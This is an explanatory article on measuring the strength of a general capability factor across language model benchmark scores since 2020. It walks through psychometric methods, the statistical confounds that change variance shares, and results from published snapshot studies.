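# The strength of the general capability factor in language model benchmark scores since 2020

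## What a general factor is and how its strength is measured

Benchmarks for large language models are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, covering subjects such as competition mathematics, programming, law and medicine. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, even when the subjects have little in common. A general factor is a single number for each model, calculated from all of its scores, that captures as much of the difference between models as one number can. The factor is strong if that number largely predicts how a model will do on any given benchmark, and weak if models are good at different things, so that a model's high biology score is a poor predictor of its programming score.

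Measuring a general factor starts with a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores as entries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) assembles one from 39 models and 14 benchmarks, covering February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of its cells are filled, because evaluators stop running old benchmarks on new models and the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. An analyst therefore has to choose a battery (the set of benchmarks in one analysis) and usually keeps only the models with a score on every benchmark in it. For example, in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), only 96 of 548 model configurations from a public leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the battery. A configuration is one base model under one reasoning or effort setting.

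### Spearman and the positive manifold

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Charles Spearman's 1904 paper *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* reports the correlation between every pair of six measures for boys at a preparatory school: Classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination (the ability to tell two musical pitches apart) and musical talent. A correlation runs from −1 to 1; at 1 the two measures rise and fall in exact step, and at 0 they have no linear relation. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent. Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination, which is hard to explain by shared content.

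Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity were all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". Psychologists now call this the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. The pattern behind it, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, is called the positive manifold and is very common. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, for example, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive. Krakauer applies the definition to language models, counting a pair of benchmarks only if at least five models have scores on both, and finds that all 28 correlations are positive.

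The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* that when all the correlations in a set of variables are positive (a positive manifold), algebra guarantees one dominant factor on which every variable loads positively (a loading is the correlation between a test and a factor). This does not prove that a single ability causes the scores. Krakauer accordingly separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a supposed mental capacity that would explain the regularity. This section concerns only psychometric *g*. Its existence is rarely in doubt for language models, so the interesting question is how large it is.

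### From scores to a variance share

Suppose a group of models has scores on three benchmarks. The analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean zero and variance one. Without this step, a benchmark with a wide scale would outweigh the others. Zhu's battery, for instance, mixes accuracy percentages with an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.

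The next step is to correlate every pair of columns and set out the results in a correlation matrix. Here is an invented one:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Science | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first principal component, or PC1, is the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights add up to one. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with PC1, and the third is the remaining variance. For this matrix, the weights in PC1 are about 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, so the three benchmarks count almost equally. The eigenvalues are 2.40, 0.41 and 0.18, which add up to 3, apart from rounding, because each standardised benchmark has a variance of one.

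The variance share is the fraction of the battery's total variance that PC1 captures. It equals the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks, here 2.40 / 3, or about 80%. Its minimum is one divided by the number of benchmarks, here a third, because every eigenvalue is 1 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated. Its maximum is 100%, when they are perfectly correlated.

There is a shortcut that helps when reading published figures. If all the correlations in a battery of K benchmarks equal the same value r, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 + (K − 1)r. The invented matrix has a mean correlation of 0.7, which gives 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.40, the same as the full calculation to two decimal places. Running the formula backwards turns a published share into an implied mean correlation:

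implied mean correlation = (K × share − 1) / (K − 1)

This is useful because the same average correlation produces different shares in batteries of different lengths.

Spearman did not have this method, but it also works on his table. The largest eigenvalue of his six-by-six matrix is about 4.1, or about 68% of the total variance. That is high for human data, but four of his six measures were school subjects, and his sample had at most 33 boys.

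### The human yardstick

In people, the first principal component of a battery of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) is the largest compilation with an average in this range, covering 97 samples and 52,340 people. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, about the same as in Western samples. The standard deviation across samples was 12.9 points, so a share of 35% or 58% would not be unusual. Shalizi gives a lower typical figure of around a third, with a range from a quarter to two-thirds.

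The estimates disagree partly because the 40 to 60% refers to principal components, while Warne and Burningham fitted a different kind of model, described below, and partly because test batteries differ. A share in this range can also arise from random positive correlations, so it does not by itself show that anything underlies the scores. Shalizi generated a thousand random correlation matrices for five imaginary tests, with only positive entries, and fitted a single factor to each. The factor described 47% of the variance on average, and 43% when he repeated the exercise with six tests. The human range is still a useful comparison for language models, whose shares are often well above it, but 60% is not a meaningful threshold.

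### Components and factors

Any test score contains some noise. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a benchmark with few questions gives a rougher estimate than one with many. The reliability of a benchmark is the fraction of its score variance across models that reflects real differences between them. Noise lowers the correlations between benchmarks, and Spearman showed how to correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities.

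He checked the formula with a shooting target marked with numbered horizontal bands. A man and a woman each fired at the same sequence of numbers over repeated rounds. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52, but the man's own rounds correlated with one another at only 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1, which is correct because both were aiming at the same bands.

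Principal component analysis (PCA) makes no allowance for this kind of noise. The 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix represent each benchmark's whole variance, and PCA tries to capture all of it. *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2003) explains that common-factor analysis instead splits each test's variance into a common part, which the factors account for, and a unique part, which includes both random error and real variation specific to that test. In principal axis factoring, a widely used version, the analyst replaces each 1 on the diagonal with an estimate of that test's common part, called its communality, and then computes the eigenvalues.

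In the three-benchmark example, a single factor reproduces all three correlations exactly, with loadings of about 0.97 on mathematics, 0.83 on coding and 0.72 on science. Each correlation is the product of two loadings (for example, 0.97 × 0.83 is about 0.8). Squaring the loadings gives communalities of 0.93, 0.69 and 0.52, which sum to 2.14. The factor therefore accounts for 2.14 / 3 of the total variance, or about 71%, compared with 80% for PC1. The nine-point difference is variance that PC1 includes but the factor model treats as specific to individual benchmarks.

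Some researchers report a more confusing measure, the common-variance share, which divides the variance a factor explains by the common variance only. In the example it must be 100%, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance. The same would have been true in Zhu, where every rule for choosing the number of factors selected one factor. Zhu therefore extracted three factors and reports that the first carried 74.5% of the common variance. On the same 96 configurations, PC1 carried 79.4% of the total variance.

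*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance. Zhu's 74.5% has a different denominator, so the similarity between the two figures is not meaningful.

Which method is better depends on the purpose. Preacher and MacCallum recommend PCA for compressing data and factor analysis for explaining correlations, though the two give similar results when communalities are all high. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that methods that ignore measurement error, including PCA, extract "capabilities" that fit the particular benchmarks too closely and carry over poorly to new ones. For tracking change, using the same method throughout matters more than which method is used.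 In the example, switching methods is enough to lower the figure from 80% to 71%, which could look like a weakening factor.

### Correlated factors

An analyst who extracts more than one factor has to decide how to orient them, because infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Choosing one of these sets is called rotation. Analysts usually aim for each factor to load heavily on its own group of tests, with one factor for mathematics benchmarks and another for coding, for example. Orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets them correlate and estimates how strongly.

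Preacher and MacCallum argue that oblique rotation is almost always safer, and they use boxes as an example. Length, width and thickness are separate dimensions, but long boxes tend to be wide as well. In 10,000 simulated boxes, the correlations between pairs of dimensions were 0.60, 0.37 and 0.22, so an orthogonal solution, which assumes uncorrelated factors, would have contradicted the data. If the factors are independent, oblique rotation gives nearly the same answer as orthogonal rotation.

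Human abilities show the same pattern as the boxes. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, gave 436 adults three batteries of mental tests. The first battery yielded five factors, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.26 (figural reasoning with memory) to 0.88 (numerical reasoning with perceptual fluency). For each battery, the researchers then extracted a second-order factor, *g*, from the factors. The three *g* factors correlated with one another at 0.99 or above.

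For language models, the second quantity to measure, alongside the variance share, is the correlation between domain factors. If a mathematics factor and a coding factor correlate at 0.9, a model's standing in one closely predicts its standing in the other, whereas at 0.3 it predicts little. Researchers often skip the factor model and directly correlate two benchmarks, or two averages of benchmarks. The result is easier to understand, but noise lowers it, and Spearman's correction for noise requires reliabilities that leaderboards seldom publish.

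### Other measures of strength

Other common measures include the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, which compares the variance explained by PC1 with that explained by the next component. This ratio is unstable when the second eigenvalue is small. For example, a drop in the second eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the ratio but barely changes PC1's share of the variance. The participation ratio, which Krakauer calls effective dimensionality, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It uses every eigenvalue and ranges from 1, when one component explains all the variance, to the number of benchmarks, when the variance is spread evenly.

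The remaining two are rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, the analyst keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component worth keeping should account for more variance than a single standardised benchmark does. Preacher and MacCallum find little justification for the rule, since other researchers have found that it both overestimates and underestimates the number of factors. In the invented 1967 case that gives their paper its title, an operations researcher named Tom Swift measured 63 metal boxes on 11 properties, all functions of five basic ones. The Kaiser rule kept three components, which accounted for 90.7% of the variance but missed the true structure.

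Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, uses simulation to set the threshold an eigenvalue must exceed. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real data, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real eigenvalues that exceed the random ones. Zhu sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues, and Krakauer generates the random data by shuffling the actual scores. With few models, chance alone can produce a first eigenvalue well above 1, which the Kaiser rule would accept. Parallel analysis accounts for this, so its result depends on the number of models as well as on the correlations.

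All the measures except parallel analysis can be worked out from the invented three-benchmark matrix:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance share | 2.40 / 3 | 80% |
| Implied mean correlation | (3 × 0.80 − 1) / 2 | 0.70 |
| Share of total variance, one common factor | 2.14 / 3 | 71% |
| Common-variance share, one common factor | 2.14 / 2.14 | 100% |
| First eigenvalue to second | 2.40 / 0.41 | about 5.8 |
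| Participation ratio | 3² / (2.40² + 0.41² + 0.18²) | about 1.5 |
| Kaiser rule | eigenvalues above 1 | 1 factor |

### What counts as a change

A cohort is a group of models released within the same period. The general factor has grown stronger since 2020 if its variance share is higher in later cohorts than in earlier ones, and weaker if the share is lower. Similarly, domain factors such as mathematics and coding have become more or less closely related if the correlation between them has risen or fallen from one cohort to the next. Testing either claim requires calculating the same statistic in the same way for at least two cohorts. A single matrix that pools models from several years gives only one share, so it cannot show a trend.

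Neither claim is about whether models are getting better. Standardising removes each benchmark's average before the correlations are calculated, so if every model in a later cohort scored twenty points higher on every benchmark than its counterpart in an earlier one, the correlations and the share would be the same. Average scores can even rise while the share falls. Between Krakauer's models of March 2023 to March 2024 and those of April to September 2024, mean performance on five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% while the share fell from 92% to 77%, though the size of the fall is uncertain because only 19 models in the whole dataset have scores on all five. In everyday talk about AI, "general" usually means that a system can do many things. In this statistical sense, it means that models that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others, so a cohort of uniformly excellent models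 with small, unrelated differences between them would have a weak general factor.

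## What changes the variance share when the underlying structure stays the same

Two cohorts can have different variance shares even when the abilities behind the scores are related in the same way in both. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks, the number of models, the span of release dates, the noise in the scores and how the analyst handles missing scores. Simple formulas describe most of these effects, so a reader can estimate how much of a published rise or fall would have appeared even if the models had not changed.

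### The number and choice of benchmarks

The formula for equal correlations comes from giving every benchmark the same weight. If each of K standardised benchmarks has a weight of 1/√K, the squared weights add up to one, and the variance of the weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix divided by K. The matrix has K ones on its diagonal and K(K − 1) other entries with a mean of r, so the variance is 1 + (K − 1)r. When all the correlations are equal, no other weights give a larger variance, so this is the largest eigenvalue, and

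share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, PC1's share of the variance is 75% with two benchmarks, 60% with five and 54% with twelve. The share therefore falls when an evaluator adds benchmarks that correlate with the rest exactly as the old ones did. Converting shares into implied mean correlations removes this effect. PC1 carried 79.4% of the variance in Zhu's twelve-benchmark battery, which implies a mean correlation of 0.775, and 90% in Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, which implies 0.875. A five-benchmark battery with Zhu's implied correlation would have a share of 82%, so battery length accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two studies' shares.

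The conversion is exact only when the correlations are equal. If they vary, PC1 can put more weight on the benchmarks that correlate best with the others. Its share is then higher than the formula gives, and a mean correlation calculated from that share is too high. Krakauer reports the mean correlation and the share for four cohorts, and the formula matches the share to within a point for three of them. In the fourth, which has only four models, the mean correlation of 0.43 should give 57%, but the actual share is 64%.

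The conversion also cannot correct for adding or removing benchmarks. If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the share is 92.5%. Adding a fifth that correlates at 0.5 with each of them lowers the share to 81%, even though the models and their scores on the first four benchmarks are unchanged.

In Krakauer's data, the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance drops from 90% to 62% when a sixth benchmark is added to a battery of five. The five are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The sixth is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The largest eigenvalue falls from 4.50 out of 5 to 3.73 out of 6, and the number of models with complete scores falls from 19 to 9. MMLU-Pro and HumanEval correlate at only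 0.04. These figures don't separate the effect of the new benchmark from the effect of losing ten models.

### The span of release dates

Newer models usually score higher than older ones across benchmarks. This shared trend makes benchmark scores correlate even if models released at the same time have unrelated strengths.

To see how much, suppose that every pair of benchmarks correlates at r among models released at the same time, and set the variance of those models' scores on each benchmark to 1. Now pool models from a longer window, over which a shared trend adds a variance of t to every benchmark. Because the trend moves all the benchmarks together, it also adds t to the covariance between any two of them. The covariance is now r + t and each variance is 1 + t, so

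pooled correlation = (r + t) / (1 + t)

For a battery of five benchmarks:

| Trend variance t | Pooled correlation if r = 0.5 | Share if r = 0.5 | Share if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 90% | 80% |

In the last column, where the trend variance is three times the variance among contemporaries, the share is 80% even when contemporaries' scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated.

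Doubling the release window quadruples t. If models are released evenly over W years and scores rise by b points a year, the trend variance is (bW)² / 12, the variance of a uniform distribution of width bW. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and found slopes from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. The table below assumes a slope of 20 points a year, a standard deviation of 8 points among models released at the same time, r = 0.5 and five benchmarks.

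| Window | Trend variance t | Pooled correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.13 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 1 year | 0.52 | 0.67 | 74% |
| 2 years | 2.08 | 0.84 | 87% |
| 3 years | 4.69 | 0.91 | 93% |

The share would fall by 22 points between a two-year cohort and a six-month one even if contemporaries' abilities were related in the same way in both. Krakauer treats the trend within a six-month period as negligible. That is reasonable for MMLU, where six months of progress adds a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. It is less safe for MATH, where it adds 4.9 points, which could be a large part of the difference between contemporaries. Krakauer's second and third periods last 13 and 6 months, so if models were evenly spaced in time and the slopes were equal, t would be nearly five times as large in the second period as in the third.

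Real benchmarks have different slopes, but the algebra is similar. Zhu shows that a linear date trend adds a single component to the covariance matrix. Its entry for two benchmarks is the product of their slopes times the variance of the release dates. If all the slopes are positive, this component moves all the scores in the same direction, which raises the first eigenvalue much more than the others. Zhu and Krakauer both remove this component by regressing the scores on date, then analyse the residuals.

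Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that the correlations in its table of benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, which tests reading comprehension on long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily disagree with those of other benchmarks.

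Model size has the same effect as release date, since larger models tend to do better across benchmarks. A cohort that includes both small models meant for laptops and the largest commercial models will have a higher share than a cohort of only the largest, even if both cover the same months.

### Noise and saturation

Noise lowers the general factor's share of variance by weakening the observed correlations between benchmarks. For two equally reliable benchmarks, Spearman's correction implies that the expected observed correlation is the true correlation times the reliability.

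A cohort of closely matched models appears to have a weaker general factor than a mixed one, even if its abilities are just as closely related, because noise accounts for more of the variance in its scores. Suppose five benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.90 between every pair. Without noise, the general factor's share of the variance would be 92%. Sampling error alone adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 400-question benchmark if a model answers about 80% of the questions correctly. With this much noise on each benchmark, if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96, the observed correlation is 0.87 and the share is 89%. If the standard deviation of the true scores is only 4 points, the reliability is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.72 and the share is 78%.

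Factor analysis does not solve this problem. It keeps noise out of the factor, but the factor's share of total variance still falls. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, a single common factor accounts for exactly r of the total variance, so its share in this example would drop from 87% to 72%.

As a benchmark saturates, random error makes up more of the remaining differences in score. Krakauer measures how well a benchmark separates models by the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and calls the benchmark saturated when this approaches zero. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the process question by question. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest current models, because they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve,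 a fixed benchmark has fewer questions in this useful range.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the models' abilities, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), always have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that abilities on different benchmarks always correlate at 0.90. As the average accuracy p rises towards 100%, the standard deviation of true accuracy shrinks roughly in proportion to p(1 − p). Sampling noise shrinks only in proportion to its square root, so noise gradually catches up with the real differences. With five benchmarks of 400 questions each:

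| Average accuracy | True spread between models | Sampling noise | Reliability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.96 | 89% |
| 80% | 8.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.94 | 88% |
| 95% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.83 | 79% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.50 | 56% |

These approximations count only sampling error. They suggest that saturation does little harm until quite late and then a great deal. The point at which it begins depends on the benchmark, because some have a practical ceiling below 100%. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time, and they levelled off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond.

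The table is symmetrical, so an average accuracy of 5% has the same effect as one of 95%. Very hard new benchmarks therefore have the same weakness as saturated old ones. In Zhu's battery, most scores on the physics benchmark CritPt are close to the floor, with a few models far above the rest. Replacing a saturated benchmark with one that hardly any model can do would not restore the lost spread.

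Saturation also makes the relationship between two benchmarks curved, because scores on one may level off while scores on the other are still rising. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it understates a relationship that is close but curved. Epoch AI uses rank correlations for this reason. The choice of method can change the variance share more than any plausible trend would. In Zhu's study, the first factor's share of common variance was 74.5% with ordinary correlations, 91.8% after converting accuracies to log-odds, and 94.5% with ranks.

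### Small samples

A correlation matrix calculated from n models has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because subtracting the mean leaves only n − 1 independent differences between models. With four models, at most three components account for all the variance, so PC1, the largest, accounts for at least a third. With three models, it accounts for at least half. These minimums apply even to twelve unrelated benchmarks, for which the minimum in a large sample would be 8%.

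The same limit is useful for checking published tables. Krakauer's earliest cohort has three models and four benchmarks, with a reported share of 79% and a second eigenvalue of 1.24. With three models, only two eigenvalues can be non-zero, and they must add up to 4, so a 79% share leaves about 0.84 for the second. The reported value is about 3/2 times too large because Krakauer standardises scores with a divisor of n and then divides by n − 1 to get the correlations. This multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the share doesn't change, but 1.24 passes the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and 0.84 does not.

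Random data show how large a share chance can produce. Krakauer and Zhu both report the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue in random data, which converts into a share after division by the number of benchmarks:

| Models | Benchmarks | Share with no correlation, very large sample | 95th percentile in random data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 20% | 58% | Krakauer |
| 8 | 4 | 25% | 61% | Krakauer |
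| 19 | 5 | 20% | 41% | Krakauer |
| 22 | 4 | 25% | 45% | Krakauer |
| 96 | 12 | 8% | 15% | Zhu |

A variance share of 58% from seven models could be due to chance, although it would fall near the top of the usual range for human test batteries. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests strategic reasoning by having models play games, the first factor accounted for 38% of the variance across 12 models and 50 games. That is only narrowly above 33%, the 95th percentile for simulated data with no common factor.

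Showing that a factor exists is much easier than showing that it has changed. The sampling distribution of a correlation is lopsided when the correlation is high, so statisticians use Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the value of r. In the noise example, where the share fell from 92% to 78%, the true correlation of 0.90 becomes 1.47 and the observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.91, a difference of 0.56.

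For two cohorts of n models each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 / (n − 3)). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 at the 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 52 models per cohort. With cohorts of eight and seven models, the standard error is 0.67, which is larger than the difference itself. An observed correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.98.

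The figure of 50 models is approximate and applies to a single pair of benchmarks. Five benchmarks give ten pairs, which helps somewhat, but much less than ten independent pairs would. All ten use the same models, so their errors are correlated. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed and that models are independent, but real models often come in families that share training data and methods.

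A pair of benchmarks can have even fewer models in common than the cohort contains. Krakauer and Epoch AI both accept pairs with as few as five shared models. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.43 to 0.98.

### Gaps, filled cells and duplicate rows

Missing scores are rarely random. In Krakauer's matrix, 77% of the models have a score on MMLU, but only 21% have one on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of fixing real software bugs. Which scores are missing depends on release dates, so keeping only models with complete scores limits the sample to a particular period, and changing the set of benchmarks shifts that period.

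The cost of running benchmarks has a similar effect. Zhu's leaderboard had scores for more than 400 configurations on most academic benchmarks but for only 112 to 121 on three of the four economic ones, which imitate paid professional work. Zhu describes the 96 configurations with complete scores as the frontier systems on which the economic benchmarks have been run, and limits the conclusions to them. If evaluators run expensive benchmarks mainly on strong models, those configurations vary less in capability than the full population, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

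An analyst can keep models with missing scores by calculating each correlation from the models that have both scores. The correlations then come from different groups of models, and they may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose benchmark A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, but B and C correlate at only 0.3. No single group of models could produce all three values, and the correlation matrix has a negative eigenvalue of −0.13. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by three still gives a plausible share of 81%, but this is not a fraction of any real variance.

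Filling in missing scores with estimates can raise or lower the share. If a quarter of one benchmark's scores are missing at random and the analyst replaces them with that benchmark's average, a correlation of 0.90 with a complete benchmark drops to about 0.78. Predicting the missing scores from the other benchmark raises the correlation, because every filled value lies exactly on the regression line. If half of one benchmark's scores are missing, a true correlation of 0.70 rises to about 0.81. A method that estimates one overall ability for each model and fills all the gaps from it affects the share even more, since it assumes the single factor that the analyst wants to measure. Zhu leaves the gaps unfilled because they are structural.

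Leaderboards often list the same model several times at different reasoning settings. If each model appeared the same number of times with identical scores, the correlations would not change, but the sample would look larger than it is, so parallel analysis and Fisher's formula would both overstate the certainty of their results. In practice, scores differ between settings, and the effect on the share depends on which benchmarks improve. A setting that raises scores on every benchmark adds shared variance, while one that helps mainly with mathematics adds variance specific to mathematics.

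Zhu tested the effect of duplicates by keeping only the best-scoring configuration of each base model. The number of complete rows fell from 96 to 89, and the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Removing seven rows should not change a stable statistic by about 16 percentage points. Zhu also notes that these data only weakly determine the leading direction of the factor solution, so the jump probably reflects the instability of the common-variance share with three factors more than a general effect of duplicates.

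### Scores from different test harnesses

A test harness is the software that presents the questions to a model, sets the prompts and time limits, and marks the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, finds that scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Random variation in the harness from one score to the next adds noise and lowers the correlations. If developers test their own models with unusually favourable settings on every benchmark, the formula for the release window applies, with t now the variance of this shared advantage.

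Score collections often mix sources. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model ability from 4,605 published scores, of which 26% came from the models' developers, 34% from third-party leaderboards, 23% from Epoch AI's own evaluations and 17% from unattributed sources. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that linked older and newer models, compared with 19% on the others. In a cohort comparison on such data, a change in who ran the tests could look like a change in the models. Zhu's leaderboard study avoids this problem because one operator runs every model under a single harness. Krakauer's matrix, by contrast, combines technical reports, model cards and outside evaluations.

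A high share can also arise in a quite different way. The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks reports that PC1 explains 95% of the variance in a 23 × 10 matrix of task scores with 10 models. If the rows are tasks and the columns are models, as the dimensions suggest, standardising the columns makes the models the variables. The 95% would then mean that largely the same tasks are hard for all the models. This can be true even if a model's score on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another, so such a figure does not belong in a comparison of general factors.

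### Conditions for a fair comparison

These effects can easily push the variance share in the same direction. In a hypothetical example, an early cohort of models spans a year, scores rise by 20 points a year, and contemporaries' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. A later cohort spans six months on the same five benchmarks, which are now close to saturation, so scores rise by only 10 points a year and the standard deviation is 4. In both cohorts, noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and contemporaries' true scores correlate at 0.5. The observed correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.46 and the variance share from 72% to 57%, which an analyst could easily mistake for growing specialisation.

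A comparison that rules out these explanations has to meet five conditions:

1. Both cohorts have scores on the same benchmarks, in the same versions. Even this may not be enough. In the price-index paper, Zhu could test nine linking benchmarks for consistency across release cohorts, and six of them behaved differently in different cohorts, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data.
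2. The same harness produced all the scores, with the same rule for choosing among a model's reasoning settings.
3. The release windows are equally wide, with similar spacing of releases and a similar mix of model sizes within them.
4. No benchmark is close to its ceiling or floor in either cohort. The price-index paper has a usable threshold for recent models, which is a standard deviation of at least 10 points. If noise accounts for 2 of those points, the reliability is 0.96.
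5. The analyst reports an interval on the difference between the two shares. One way to get it is to resample base models within each cohort, recalculate both shares, subtract one from the other, and repeat this a few thousand times. Cohorts of equal size also prevent the small-sample effects from differing between them.

The fifth condition matters even with a fairly large sample. When Zhu adjusted the 96 configurations for release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7.

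The conditions also conflict. A benchmark that was challenging in 2021 is usually saturated by 2025, and one that separates the models of 2025 was often so hard that earlier models scored at the floor. Only ten of the 64 benchmarks in the price-index paper had at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and enough spread among the later models. Narrow time windows remove the trend but leave fewer models, and very few evaluators test old models on new benchmarks. Zhu's leaderboard had 89 base models with complete scores in July 2026, so two equal cohorts would have about 44 models each, slightly fewer than an analyst needs to distinguish a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.72.

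## Single snapshots of model populations, 2023 to 2026

Most published studies of the general factor analyse a single score matrix that includes every available model, regardless of release date. One such snapshot cannot show a trend, though comparing the results of several by date might seem to. Researchers have published at least eight since 2023, on models released from about 2020 to 2025.

The studies' headline figures range from 65% to 95% but measure different things. The easiest common measure is the mean correlation between benchmarks, which some studies report and which can be derived for others from the variance share or the loadings. The mean correlation also sets a minimum for PC1's share, given by the formula for equal correlations.

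### Models from before 2023

The oldest population is probably the one on the leaderboard for GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 collection of English tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of the 88 models listed there on ten subtests. The mean rank correlation between subtests was 0.84. Every rule for choosing the number of factors selected a single factor, which accounted for 85% of the total variance under principal axis factoring.

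GLUE is a narrow set of tests. Two of the ten subtests are versions of the same inference task, and all ten use short English texts. Scores on some subtests were also close to the maximum. On the sentiment test SST-2, the models averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. Its loading on the factor was still 0.95, because the small differences between models put them in much the same order as the other subtests did.

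Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, covered a broader set of tasks and reached a different conclusion. They used scores from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which tests models on tasks from summarising news to solving equations. Their 29 models date from May 2020, when GPT-3 came out, to January 2023, and range from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters. They used 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those with many missing scores or no clear cognitive basis, and one near-duplicate.

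The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 and the median 0.60. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, correlated at 0.96, while GSM8K correlated at only 0.15 with BLiMP, a grammar test. A few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

To choose the number of factors, Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs how well a model fits against how many factors it needs. It selected three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. After an oblique rotation, the factors correlated as follows:

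| Pair of factors | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.53 |

The 33% understates the strength of the general factor because rotation spreads the shared variance over all the factors, which usually makes the largest rotated factor much smaller than PC1. With 27 tasks and a mean correlation of 0.56, PC1 must capture at least 58% of the variance. That is well above the human average of 46% from Warne and Burningham but far below the figure for GLUE. The same data can have both a strong first component and three distinguishable factors.

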